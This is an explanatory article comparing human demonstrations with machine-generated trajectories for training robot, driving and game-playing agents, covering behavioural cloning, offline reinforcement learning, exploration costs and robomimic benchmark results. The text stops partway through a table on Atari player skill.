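# Human demonstrations and synthetic trajectories in training agents for real-world control

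## Agents, trajectories and the sources of training data

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again, such as the software that drives a car or moves a robot arm. Engineers can write an agent's rules by hand, but researchers increasingly train agents on examples instead. Some examples are recordings of people driving a car or steering a robot arm by remote control. Others record a machine acting on its own, whether at random, by following a script or by practising in a simulator. Researchers disagree about whether agents for the physical world need the human recordings.

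The question is pressing because robot data are scarce. Developers of language models could use text that people had already written. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). No comparable public stock exists for robots, so more data has to be made. The largest open collection of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*.

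### A robot arm and a can

In a common test of robot learning, a simulated arm lifts a drink can out of a large bin and puts it in a smaller one. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) used this as one of eight tasks in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Twenty times a second, the agent receives an observation containing the position and orientation of the can and the gripper. In another version, camera images replace the can's coordinates. The agent outputs an action made up of seven numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves, three set how it rotates, and the last opens or closes its fingers.

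The policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network and often probabilistic, in which case π(a|o) is the probability of action a given observation o. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it slightly more generally, as a function of an internal state that the agent updates after each observation, so the action can depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current camera frame. The state, s, is the full condition of the arm, can and bins. An observation includes only what the sensors deliver, and a camera may miss part of the state.

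A trajectory is a record of every observation and action as a policy runs. A demonstration is a trajectory that shows the task being done. One experienced operator's demonstrations of the can task averaged 116 steps, or a little under six seconds.

The reward, r, is a number that scores each step. Here it is 1 when the can is in the small bin and 0 otherwise. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return:

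J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], averaged over the trajectories that π produces

If γ is 0.99 and the episode ends at success, the return is about 0.31 when the can lands after 116 steps and about 0.05 when it lands after 304 steps, the average for the two least experienced operators in the same study. If the can never lands, the return is zero.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy outputs the recorded action and the probability that physics then produces the next state. The designer controls only the policy, but changing it takes the arm into different situations. Data recorded under one policy may therefore contain few of the situations that another will meet, a mismatch called distribution shift.

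### Learning by trial, from a fixed record, or by copying

In online reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own training data. It runs its current policy, records what happens, adjusts the network to make actions followed by a high return more likely, and repeats the process. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never puts a can in a bin, so a reward of 0 or 1 gives the algorithm very little information. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore used a denser reward to train their own agent on the can task, but training still took 7.2 million steps. At twenty steps a second, that is 100 hours of uninterrupted movement.

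Offline reinforcement learning also aims for a high J(π), but the algorithm learns from a fixed set of trajectories, and the agent takes no actions of its own until training is over. The person or program that produced the actions in the dataset is called the behaviour policy. To improve on this policy, the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if the gripper had closed a moment sooner or approached from the other side. Levine and colleagues consider these "what if" questions the fundamental difficulty of offline reinforcement learning, because the dataset may contain no examples of such actions.

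Behavioural cloning drops the reward altogether. It is ordinary supervised learning: each recorded observation is a question, the demonstrator's action is the answer, and training adjusts the policy to minimise the average over the dataset of

−log π(a|o)

If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6, so the loss heavily penalizes a policy for treating the demonstrator's choice as nearly impossible. Where a policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities, the squared distance from the recorded action is used as the loss. The loss does not depend on whether the recorded action was good.

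One small dataset from the can study shows why that matters. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one trajectory that places the can in the bin and another that tosses it out of the robot's workspace. Cloning gives the two equal weight. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so in principle it can learn to place the can and ignore the tosses. In principle it can also combine a recorded path from A to B with another from B to C to get from A to C. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*, a collection of benchmark datasets.

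### Where trajectories come from

Generating actions at random takes fewer resources than any other method. In a simulator it requires only processor time, and *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats random trajectories as the naive baseline for collecting data. In the can task, they would consist almost entirely of an arm moving aimlessly near a can.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can supply trajectories at any level of skill up to their best, because a researcher can save copies of the policy during training and run each copy later. Mandlekar and colleagues saved 13 copies of their can agent and ran each one 300 times for 150 steps, which gave 585,000 steps of data. Most of the copies never succeeded, while the last few succeeded in roughly 70 to 80% of attempts. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists further recipes: an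 expert alone, an expert with one action in five chosen at random, a blend of 80% random and 20% expert data, or everything the agent recorded while it was learning. Once an agent is trained, generating more data takes very little extra effort, but the agent cannot demonstrate a task it has not learned. On three of the five simulated tasks in the can study, the reinforcement learning algorithm failed even after substantial tuning, so machine-generated data exist only for the two easiest.

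A hand-written controller or planner relies on an engineer's knowledge instead of learning. The intelligent driver model, a formula from traffic research, sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the car in front and the difference in their speeds. A planner for the can might read the can's exact coordinates from the simulator, place the gripper above them, lower it and close the fingers. Engineers have to build the program and the simulator, but generating more data after that takes little extra work. Understanding AI reports that the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, generated 5,704 hours of robot trajectories this way across 94,200 simulated environments. Such trajectories tend to be competent and regular, but they are limited to what the programmer thought of.

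People supply trajectories in several ways, and the recordings differ in how directly a robot can use them. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot while a computer logs its sensors and commands. The operators in the can study moved simulated arms with smartphones, some from thousands of miles away. The recordings fit the robot closely because the robot made the movements. Teleoperation is also expensive, since it takes a robot and a person to run it. Potter, who notes this, adds that the operator often cannot feel what the gripper is touching and that only a fraction of the recordings seem to end up useful. When several people contribute, the data mixes quick, clean movements with detours and missed grasps.

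Driving logs come from cars that carry sensors through everyday traffic. They record the actions of people who would have been driving anyway, so the expense is in the instrumented cars. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) is a driving simulator built on one such collection, which holds more than 250 hours of dense city traffic in nine-second pieces. The logs give the position and velocity of every car, cyclist and pedestrian, but not pedal or steering-wheel positions, so researchers have to infer the acceleration and steering from the motion.

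Wearable devices can record human demonstrations without a robot. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cleaners who wore cameras under the brims of their caps. Other companies use gloves or exoskeletons that force the wearer to move like a robot. With these devices, companies can collect data on everyday chores in ordinary homes, but they must then translate the movements of a human hand into movements for a robot's gripper.

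Existing video is the most plentiful source, but it doesn't include the commands that produced what it shows. Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in *Dungeons and Data*, where the recordings of 1.5 million human games of NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, lacked the players' keystrokes. They trained one network to guess the action that led from each screen to the next, then trained another to imitate the guessed actions.

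### Trajectories of mixed origin

Many datasets are partly human and partly synthetic. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany et al., 2023) turned 10 human demonstrations of a task into 1,000. Its program cuts each demonstration into segments, one for each object the arm handles, then shifts and rotates each segment so that the gripper moves the same way relative to the object in its new position. It joins the segments, runs the result, and keeps only the attempts that succeed. The program generates the new trajectories, but every grasp in them comes from a human demonstration. The method is now a standard tool, and *Isaac Lab* (2025), a robot simulation framework, includes a version that can start from a single demonstration.

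Cloning also blurs the line between human and synthetic data. In D4RL, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on 25 human demonstrations of each simulated robot-hand task, ran it on its own, and combined its trajectories with the demonstrations in equal parts. The policy chose the actions in the added half, but it had learned only from the human demonstrations.

Waymax starts each scene with one second of real logged traffic, after which learned models or rules can control the road users. One of the supplied rules keeps each car on the path its real driver took but sets its speed with a formula called the intelligent driver model. The label "human" can mislead in D4RL, where the traffic data with that name come entirely from the same formula. The CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes how VideoManip turns a video of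 a person into movements for a robotic hand, then produces many variations of them in simulation.

A trajectory's label has to specify both who acted in the trajectory and where the behaviour came from. A trajectory is usually called synthetic if no person acted in it, but most of its content may still come from people.

### The case for human data

Hambro and colleagues write that learning directly from human data is "essential for making progress on real-world problems ..." (reinforcement learning). The argument for this claim, assembled from their paper and related work, has four premises and a conclusion.

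1. Trial and error on physical systems is too slow and too dangerous. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, observe that algorithms typically perform very badly for millions of steps before they perform well. That is tolerable in an accurate simulator, but not where actions have real consequences.

2. Human behaviour has properties that machine-generated data lack. NetHack players differ in expertise, play for fun or discovery as well as for points, and look things up in a wiki. In the can study, Mandlekar and colleagues add that people may act on what happened earlier, or on the quirks of the control device, and not purely on the current observation.

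3. Undirected human activity covers more of what can happen. The NetHack recordings come from nearly 50,000 players and include some 22,000 wins, along with late stages of the game that no program had reached at the time. The synthetic set that accompanies them holds about 100,000 games by one hand-written bot.

4. Benchmarks built on synthetic data mislead about deployment. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes datasets made by reinforcement learning agents as unrepresentative of the situations that arise in the real world, and Fu and colleagues warn in D4RL of a "misleading sense of progress".

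Conclusion: agents for real-world control need to learn from human data.

The cost of trial and error is a reason to learn from recordings of any origin, and Hester and colleagues would accept data from a previous controller, "either human or machine". The argument needs the claims about human behaviour and coverage to show that the recordings should be of people. The claim about benchmarks answers the objection that methods trained on synthetic data already score well. The conclusion is that human data are necessary, which is much stronger than the claim that they help. An experiment in which demonstrations speed up learning supports only the claim that they help. A single capable agent trained without any human data would refute the claim of necessity for its task.

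## The time and danger of trial and error on physical systems

An agent that learns by trial and error cannot learn much until it comes across a reward. On a physical system, this search takes up robot hours, and some wrong actions break equipment or hurt people. The time and danger depend on how many attempts a task takes and what happens when an attempt fails.

### The search for a first reward

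Suppose a task requires 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only if all 20 are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, so on average it needs 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million, to get its first reward. At 10 seconds an attempt, a robot would have to work for 121 days without a break. With 30 choices, the average is about a billion attempts, which would take 340 years. Near misses don't help the agent, because an attempt with 19 right choices gets the same reward, zero, as an attempt with none.

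In real tasks, it's hard to say how many steps amount to a choice with one right answer. An arm takes more than 100 steps to move a can into a bin, but many different paths get it there. The simpler example is mainly useful for showing how fast the time grows, since ten more choices multiply it by about a thousand.

Random trial and error rarely earns a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018), random play earns about one reward in half a million steps. In *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), a random player scored zero in all 100 games it played.

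Grasping is often the hard step for a robot arm. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, rewarding it only when every block was in place. They first tried hindsight experience replay, an algorithm that relabels each failed attempt as a success at moving the block to wherever it ended up. With this method, the arm stacked two blocks in 0% of attempts. An arm that moves at random almost never picks up a block, so there were no lifts to relabel. The team then recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. A policy cloned from them stacked two blocks 65% of the time and three blocks 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning combined with the demonstrations reached 99% on both tasks.

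The exponential growth comes from choosing actions at random, though, and an agent can learn by trial and error without doing so. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a diver who starts at the top left of a square grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest in the bottom right corner may hold treasure. She reaches it only if she moves right at every step, and the button for "right" varies from cell to cell. On a grid with 50 rows, a diver who presses buttons at random needs about 10¹⁵ dives on average to reach the chest. If she instead assumes that the treasure is there and moves right wherever she has learned the button, she learns the button for at least one new cell per dive and reaches the chest within 50 dives.

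If the 20-choice task had this structure, the robot would need at most 20 attempts, or a little over three minutes. But the optimistic diver knows where the chest is and can tell one cell from another. Osband and colleagues note that optimistic methods work reasonably well when a computer can list every state, but that nobody had yet made them practical for larger problems. A robot with a camera has far too many observations to list. Most reinforcement learning at the time explored by adding random variation to whatever the agent currently judged best, and with that method the number of attempts again grows exponentially with the number of choices.

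### What one demonstration changes

A single successful trajectory can remove the need to search for the reward. Salimans and Chen start their agent near the end of a recorded game, just short of the reward. Once the agent matches the recorded score in at least 20% of attempts, they move the starting point back a little, repeating this until it starts from the beginning.

In the 20-choice task, this leaves one unknown choice at each stage, which the agent needs about two attempts to get right. Twenty stages take about 40 attempts, or less than seven minutes at 10 seconds each, compared with 121 days. A 30-choice task takes about ten minutes, compared with 340 years. The total number of steps grows with the square of the task's length.

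Salimans and Chen trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration that scored 71,500, and the agent scored 74,500. Training took about 50 billion frames, or about 26 years of play at 60 frames a second. The demonstration spared the agent the search for a way through the game, but the agent still had to do nearly all of the practice. The method also requires putting the agent into any state along the recording. A game emulator can do that instantly, but a real arm can start with a plug halfway into a socket only if a person or machine puts the plug there first.

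Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar benefit on physical arms without such resets. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the gripper's position with a stretch of the recorded path that slides forward during the attempt. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from that stretch, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 millimetres, unless that would move it backwards along the path. If the arm makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, AutoSERL turns the corrections off permanently.

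On five tasks, including inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon, the resulting policies succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests after 8 to 35 minutes of training. An earlier system called SERL, with 20 demonstrations but no corrections, succeeded in between 0 and 20 out of 50 after the same training time. How the program used its demonstration evidently mattered more than the number of demonstrations. AutoSERL needs only a workable path to the goal, so a planner's path could presumably replace the human one wherever an engineer can write such a planner.

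### Robot hours, wear and supervision

Early projects accepted the long hours that practice on hardware required. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) collected 50,000 grasp attempts over 700 robot hours, about a month of continuous work at 50 seconds an attempt. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Google researchers kept between 6 and 14 arms running for two months and recorded more than 800,000 attempts. Neither project relied on human demonstrations. A grasp is a short task, so even poor attempts succeed often enough to learn from, and the robot can check for itself whether it is holding something.

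Nair and colleagues calculated that, with demonstrations, their simulated arm practiced picking up and moving one block for about a million steps, or six hours of real time. They thought that much practice was feasible on a physical robot, but they judged the experience their method needed for longer, harder tasks "impractical outside of simulation". Nine years later, Liu and colleagues reported times of 8 to 35 minutes, which makes the objection that trial and error is too slow much weaker for short tasks at a fixed workstation. But their timing comparisons didn't vary the starting conditions, and a policy for a cluttered kitchen would have to handle a lot of variation.

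Besides taking up robot time, trial and error risks damage and requires human labor. Uncontrolled movements can damage an arm or whatever it hits. When a robot succeeds in inserting a plug into a socket, someone or something has to pull it out before the next attempt. In an earlier method, HIL-SERL, an operator watches the arm throughout training and takes over by teleoperation when it hovers around one spot, heads away from its target, approaches an obstacle or gets stuck. Liu and colleagues complain that operators tire, react at varying speeds and cost a lot per hour of training. AutoSERL, designed to replace HIL-SERL, makes corrections automatically. It needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, so the automatic corrections were about as useful as the human ones.

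A person still judged the results. Liu and colleagues labelled successes by hand. *RL-100* (2025) trained real robots on eight tasks, and in seven of them a supervisor pressed a key whenever the robot succeeded. Labelling takes less skill than demonstrating, but someone has to stay with the robot for as long as training lasts. In a simulator, the program can read the plug's position and score the attempt itself.

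### Crashes per mile

When a robot arm fails in a laboratory, the damage mostly stays there. A car endangers other people, and the worst outcomes are so rare that few of them occur even in a very large fleet. Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The table shows the average distance driven per crash and how long one car would take to cover it, driving day and night at 30 miles an hour.

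| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Number | Miles per crash | Driving time for one car |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 2 years |
| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million | 7.5 years |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million | 345 years |

Minor crashes are more common than this, because drivers don't report all of them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Deaths have become rarer since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024.

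A learner that needed 1,000 examples of fatal crashes would have to observe 91 billion miles of ordinary driving, which is as much as Americans drive in ten days. If it caused the crashes itself by exploring, it would kill at least 1,000 people. An untrained agent would also cause many less severe crashes. Kurin and colleagues point out that agents in training do many things a human never would, and Hester and colleagues conclude that an agent learning on a real system has to perform well from the start.

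A system that drives well has even fewer crashes to learn from. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. By the company's own comparison, human drivers covering the same distance on the same kinds of streets would have been in about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's cars were in about three, which gives a system very little to train on.

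Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of Rarity” for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why a larger pile of ordinary driving doesn't solve this. Training repeatedly adjusts a network by an average over n samples:

adjustment ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ Xᵢ

Liu and Feng treat the adjustments computed from individual samples of ordinary driving as canceling out on average, so these samples add noise but no information about safety. If a fraction ρ of the samples is critical, the average adjustment over all samples has 1/ρ times the variance it would have if the ordinary samples' adjustments were set to zero. If one sample in a million is critical, the learner needs a million times as much data for the same precision. The proof assumes that individual adjustments are about as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider plausible early in training.

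The obvious remedy is to train only on the critical moments, but someone has to identify them first. Much of a crash recording is uneventful driving before anything goes wrong. Liu and Feng argue that, besides crashes, the learner needs near misses in which the driver avoided a crash, so that training can reward successful actions as well as penalise failures. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) extends the argument to robots and medical devices.

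Human driving logs also contain almost no emergencies. Waymax, the simulator described earlier, draws on more than 250 hours of recorded city traffic. At 20 miles an hour, the recording car would cover about 5,000 miles in that time, roughly a hundredth of the average distance between police-reported crashes. The logs also cover the surrounding cars, which helps, but a learner that copies them will still see mostly safe driving.

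### Robots that learned to walk

Legged robots are the best counterexample to the premise. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk on real ground in 20 minutes, without a simulator or a demonstration. After five minutes it could inch forward. After ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance, and after fifteen it walked more carefully and stayed upright. It learned from fewer than 20,000 time steps of data, while the simulated can-moving agent described earlier trained for 7.2 million, about 360 times as many.

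Simulation also works for walking. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on one graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough terrain, and the policies then ran on a physical robot. The method needed no human demonstrations of walking, which would have been hard to collect because a person can't easily teleoperate twelve leg joints.

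Several features of walking make this possible, and the most important is probably the reward. Researchers can reward forward speed at every step, so even a random twitch that moves the robot forward a centimetre earns some reward. In the 20-choice task, this would be like rewarding each right choice as the agent makes it, so the agent could settle the choices one at a time, in about 40 tries instead of a million. Contact is also fairly simple, because a few feet press against ground that mostly stays still. A gait repeats the same movements every second or so, which gives the learner many chances to correct them.

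Only some robots can fall repeatedly without much damage or delay. The robot in *A Walk in the Park* fell repeatedly and carried on, and resetting and other overhead added about three minutes in total. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur on hardware, warns that falls "will quickly damage the hardware". The researchers still trained on the real robot, but this danger was one reason to learn from fewer attempts.

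In manipulation, a plug is either in the socket or not, and a reward for partial progress takes work to design. RL-100's reward for pushing a T-shaped block penalises the block's distance from its target position, lack of movement and jerky actions, so the system has to track the block at every step. Rewards for partial progress can also backfire. When Nair and colleagues rewarded each correctly placed block but left out the part of training that imitates the demonstrator, the agent learned to stop early, since adding a block risked knocking over the tower. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, avoided this design work on four simulated insertion tasks by having a person guide the robot by hand. Contact is also difficult, because a small error in position can jam a plug, and simulators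 struggle to reproduce that. But a failed attempt often does little harm, so practice on a real arm remains an option.

A driving agent can be rewarded at every moment for progress along its route, and a car's motion is much easier to simulate than fingers on a cable. Learning to avoid crashes is harder, because the penalty for a crash arrives very rarely, failures are unacceptable, and the outcome depends on what other people do. Liu and Feng warn that even small errors in modelling how often road users behave dangerously can spoil training in simulation.

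### Alternatives to exploring on the real system

The crash figures are a very strong reason not to let an untrained agent explore on public roads. The case against exploration is weaker for robot arms, where Liu and colleagues' agents explored on the hardware while a program corrected them, and weaker still for small walking robots.

Where real exploration is out of the question, engineers have alternatives to human data. *RARM* (2026), which computes rewards for robot arms from camera images, lists several responses to the scarcity of rewards in manipulation. One is to train in simulation, where the program has access to information that a real robot lacks, and vary the simulated conditions so that the policy carries over to hardware. Another is to collect huge amounts of experience on real robots. A third, the only one that needs people to show or correct the behaviour, is to use demonstrations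 and human interventions to reduce the practice needed.

In Nair and colleagues' block-stacking comparison, the agent without demonstrations never lifted a block, but this failure reflected the exploration methods of 2017 more than a need for human data. *Hindsight Experience Replay* had already solved the one-block version by starting half of the attempts with the block in the gripper, which made it the easiest of that paper's three tasks. Nair and colleagues reply that such a starting point is hard to find for other tasks and takes engineering effort, whereas people can give demonstrations without knowing anything about machine learning. This is a fair point about convenience. In 2019, *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* solved a similar set of stacking tasks in simulation without demonstrations.

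Training robots to manipulate objects depends largely on whether simulators and planners can supply experience that carries over to real objects. Driving agents can also practise without demonstrations, in simulation against copies of themselves. But they will eventually meet human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, so developers may need recordings of people to build or check the simulated traffic, even if the agent never copies a human driver. Because those recordings contain few emergencies, developers will have to create most of the dangerous situations themselves.

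## How human trajectories differ from machine-generated ones

The second premise of the case for human data is that human behaviour has properties that machine-generated data lack. Researchers usually name three: people act on things that the current observation doesn't show, they do the same job in different ways, and some are much better at it than others. All three make recordings harder to copy, which complicates the argument that agents need them.

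Programs can show these properties too. A script with a timer acts on more than its current observation, two planners can pass an obstacle on different sides, and the 13 saved copies of the can-moving agent ranged from hopeless to fairly good. People and programs differ in how much they show these properties, and the effect on the learner depends a lot on the learning method.

### Pauses and slow reactions

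A policy is Markovian if its action depends only on the current observation. People's behavior often isn't Markovian. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe operators who steer a simulated arm to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The operator lowers the arm to the handle, then pauses for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, before pulling. The observation barely changes during the pause.

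Suppose the operator always waits nine steps and pulls on the tenth. The dataset holds ten nearly identical observations, nine paired with "wait" and one with "pull". A Markovian policy that outputs probabilities fits this data best by pulling with probability 0.1 at every step. On average it waits nine steps, as the operator does, but one time in ten it pulls immediately, before the grip is secure, and about one time in eight it is still waiting after 20 steps. A policy that outputs a single action does worse, because minimizing squared error makes it output a tenth of a pull at every step. The arm therefore starts creeping away from the handle immediately.

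Slow reactions have a similar effect. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020), in *Atari-HEAD*, put the delay between seeing and acting at 250 to 300 milliseconds. They give an example from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The player should move left but does so 287 milliseconds late, or 17 frames at full speed. By then the ball is lost, and the recording pairs "left" with the wrong frame.

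To remove the delay, Zhang and colleagues paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Four amateurs recorded 117 hours of play across 20 games this way. In 15-minute sessions they averaged 440 points in Breakout, compared with 32 for human players in an earlier study at normal speed, and in eight games their scores were comparable to or better than the world record. The recordings are much cleaner, but they show people playing a slower game, and tasks like driving in traffic can't be paused.

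An eye tracker also recorded where the players were looking. When Zhang and colleagues gave an imitation learner a model of human gaze, its game performance rose by 115%. This supports the premise better than the pauses and delays do, because the gaze information helped the learner and a program that plays the game has no gaze to record.

Lazzati and colleagues measured how operators' actions depend on history in robot data from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations per task. They trained a network to predict the operator's next 20 actions from one observation, then tested it on held-out demonstrations. Across 90 tasks, the observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted an operator's action best. If the operators were Markovian, the current observation would predict it at least as well. A reaction time of 250 to 300 milliseconds would account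 for five or six of the ten steps, and pauses like the one at the drawer may account for some of the rest.

### Two good paths with a bad average

Suppose that half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A policy trained to output a single action a by squared error minimises

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (a = −1) and half steer right (a = +1). If a policy predicts a single action and is trained with mean squared error, its loss is lowest at a = 0, which is straight into the obstacle. The loss there is 1, compared with 2 for either safe path. More demonstrations don't help, because the optimum is always the average of the recorded actions. If 70% of demonstrators went right, the policy would steer at 0.4, which might still clip the obstacle.

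Such data are multimodal, meaning that the distribution of actions has more than one peak, or mode. One remedy is to have the network output several bell curves, each with its own probability. The policy picks one curve and acts near its centre, so it goes left or right rather than between the two. Mandlekar and colleagues used five curves for human demonstrations and plain regression for machine-generated data.

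### Robot tasks with human and machine data

The can task described earlier comes from Mandlekar and colleagues' 2021 study, known as robomimic, which remains the standard comparison of the two kinds of data. It has five simulated tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first three, an arm lifts a cube, moves a can, or fits a square nut over a rod. In the fourth, two arms take a hammer out of a lidded container, hand it over and put it in a bin. In the fifth, an arm assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it.

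One skilled operator recorded 200 demonstrations per task, with a second operator for the two-arm task. Six operators of mixed skill recorded another 300 per task for every task except the wrench task. The machine-generated data cover only the cube and can tasks and come from saved copies of the trained agents.

Three of the six learning methods show the pattern. Plain cloning predicts each action from the current observation. Cloning with memory uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next over ten-step sequences. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, trains one network to suggest actions like those in the dataset and another to estimate each action's return, then takes the suggestion with the highest estimate.

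| Task and data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, machine | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% |
| Cube, one operator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube, six operators | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can, machine | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| Can, one operator | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Can, six operators | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% |
| Nut, one operator | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Nut, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
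| Two arms, skilled pair | 17.3% | 71.3% | 7.3% |
| Two arms, mixed pairs | 11.3% | 65.3% | 2.6% |
| Wrench, one operator | 29.3% | 19.3% | 0% |

The ranking of the methods on the can task reverses between machine-generated and human data. BCQ comes first on the machine-generated set and last on both human sets, so the machine-generated results would have been a poor basis for choosing an algorithm for the human data.

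Human data can be easier to learn from than machine data. Policies trained by plain cloning lifted the cube in 65% of attempts when trained on machine data and in every attempt when trained on either human set. For the can, they succeeded in 65% of attempts with machine data, 95% with the skilled operator's data and 86% with the six operators' data.

But the human and machine datasets also differ in success rate and size. Most of the saved agents never succeeded, so the machine data consist largely of failures, which cloning imitates and BCQ can learn to avoid. The human demonstrations all end in success, so an algorithm can learn little from their rewards except speed. The machine dataset for the can task is also about 25 times as large as the skilled operator's. A fairer test would compare human demonstrations with the same number of successful machine ones, but the study has no such dataset.

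A further result suggests that the missing failures don't fully explain BCQ's trouble. Mandlekar and colleagues expected a method that uses rewards to perform almost perfectly on the paired dataset described earlier, in which half the trajectories toss the can away. BCQ succeeded in only 45% of attempts, compared with 64% for plain cloning.

They also gave BCQ the same kind of action generator as plain cloning, so at test time the two differed only in how they chose among the suggested actions. Cloning picked one at random, while BCQ picked the one with the highest estimated return. On the skilled operator's can data, cloning succeeded 95% of the time and BCQ 32%.

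### Good and bad operators

Mandlekar and colleagues split the six operators into pairs by experience and collected 100 demonstrations from each pair. The least experienced pair took an average of 357 steps to fit the nut over the rod, and the most experienced pair took 185.

| Demonstrators | Can, plain | Can, memory | Nut, plain | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced pair | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
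| Middle pair | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Most experienced pair | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Least and most experienced together | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding 100 clumsy demonstrations to 100 good ones made plain cloning worse on both tasks but helped cloning with memory, so whether poor demonstrations do harm depends partly on the method. Even so, 200 demonstrations from the single skilled operator led to 84% success on the nut task, well above the rate for any mixture of the same size.

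The operators also differed in how they solved the tasks. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the five bell curves with a single predicted action, the success rate of cloning with memory fell from 65% to 27% on the two-arm task with mixed pairs, and from 78% to 58% on the nut task with six operators. With the skilled operators' data, it fell by only two points on each task, so the conflicting actions seem to come mostly from differences between people. The evidence is less clear for the two-arm task, because the same change made almost no difference when the policy worked from camera images.

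Human data also made it hard to know when to stop training. Engineers usually hold back part of a dataset and keep the version of the policy with the lowest loss on that part. Mandlekar and colleagues tried this and held back 30% of the skilled operators' demonstrations. On the nut task, the best version of the policy succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the version with the lowest loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On the two-arm task, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The loss reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while the success rate kept climbing.

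One likely reason is that the loss measures agreement with one person's recorded action. A policy that passes the obstacle on the other side, or pulls the drawer two steps later, gets a heavy penalty even if it succeeds. In simulation, researchers can instead run every saved version of a policy 50 times and measure how often it succeeds. That isn't practical on a physical arm, so Mandlekar and colleagues used the last version there. It lifted a cube in 97% of attempts, moved a can in 73% and hung the wrench in 3%. They held back no machine-generated data for validation, so the study doesn't establish whether the problem is specific to human recordings.

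### Skill among Atari players

Skill has a larger effect where poor demonstrators fail outright. Kurin and colleagues collected about 45 hours of Atari play from website visitors, who ranged from beginners to experts. They trained imitation agents on all the recorded games, then only on those above a certain score. The table compares the agents' average scores with those of random play.

| Game | All players | Top 5% of games | Random play |
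|---|---|---|---|
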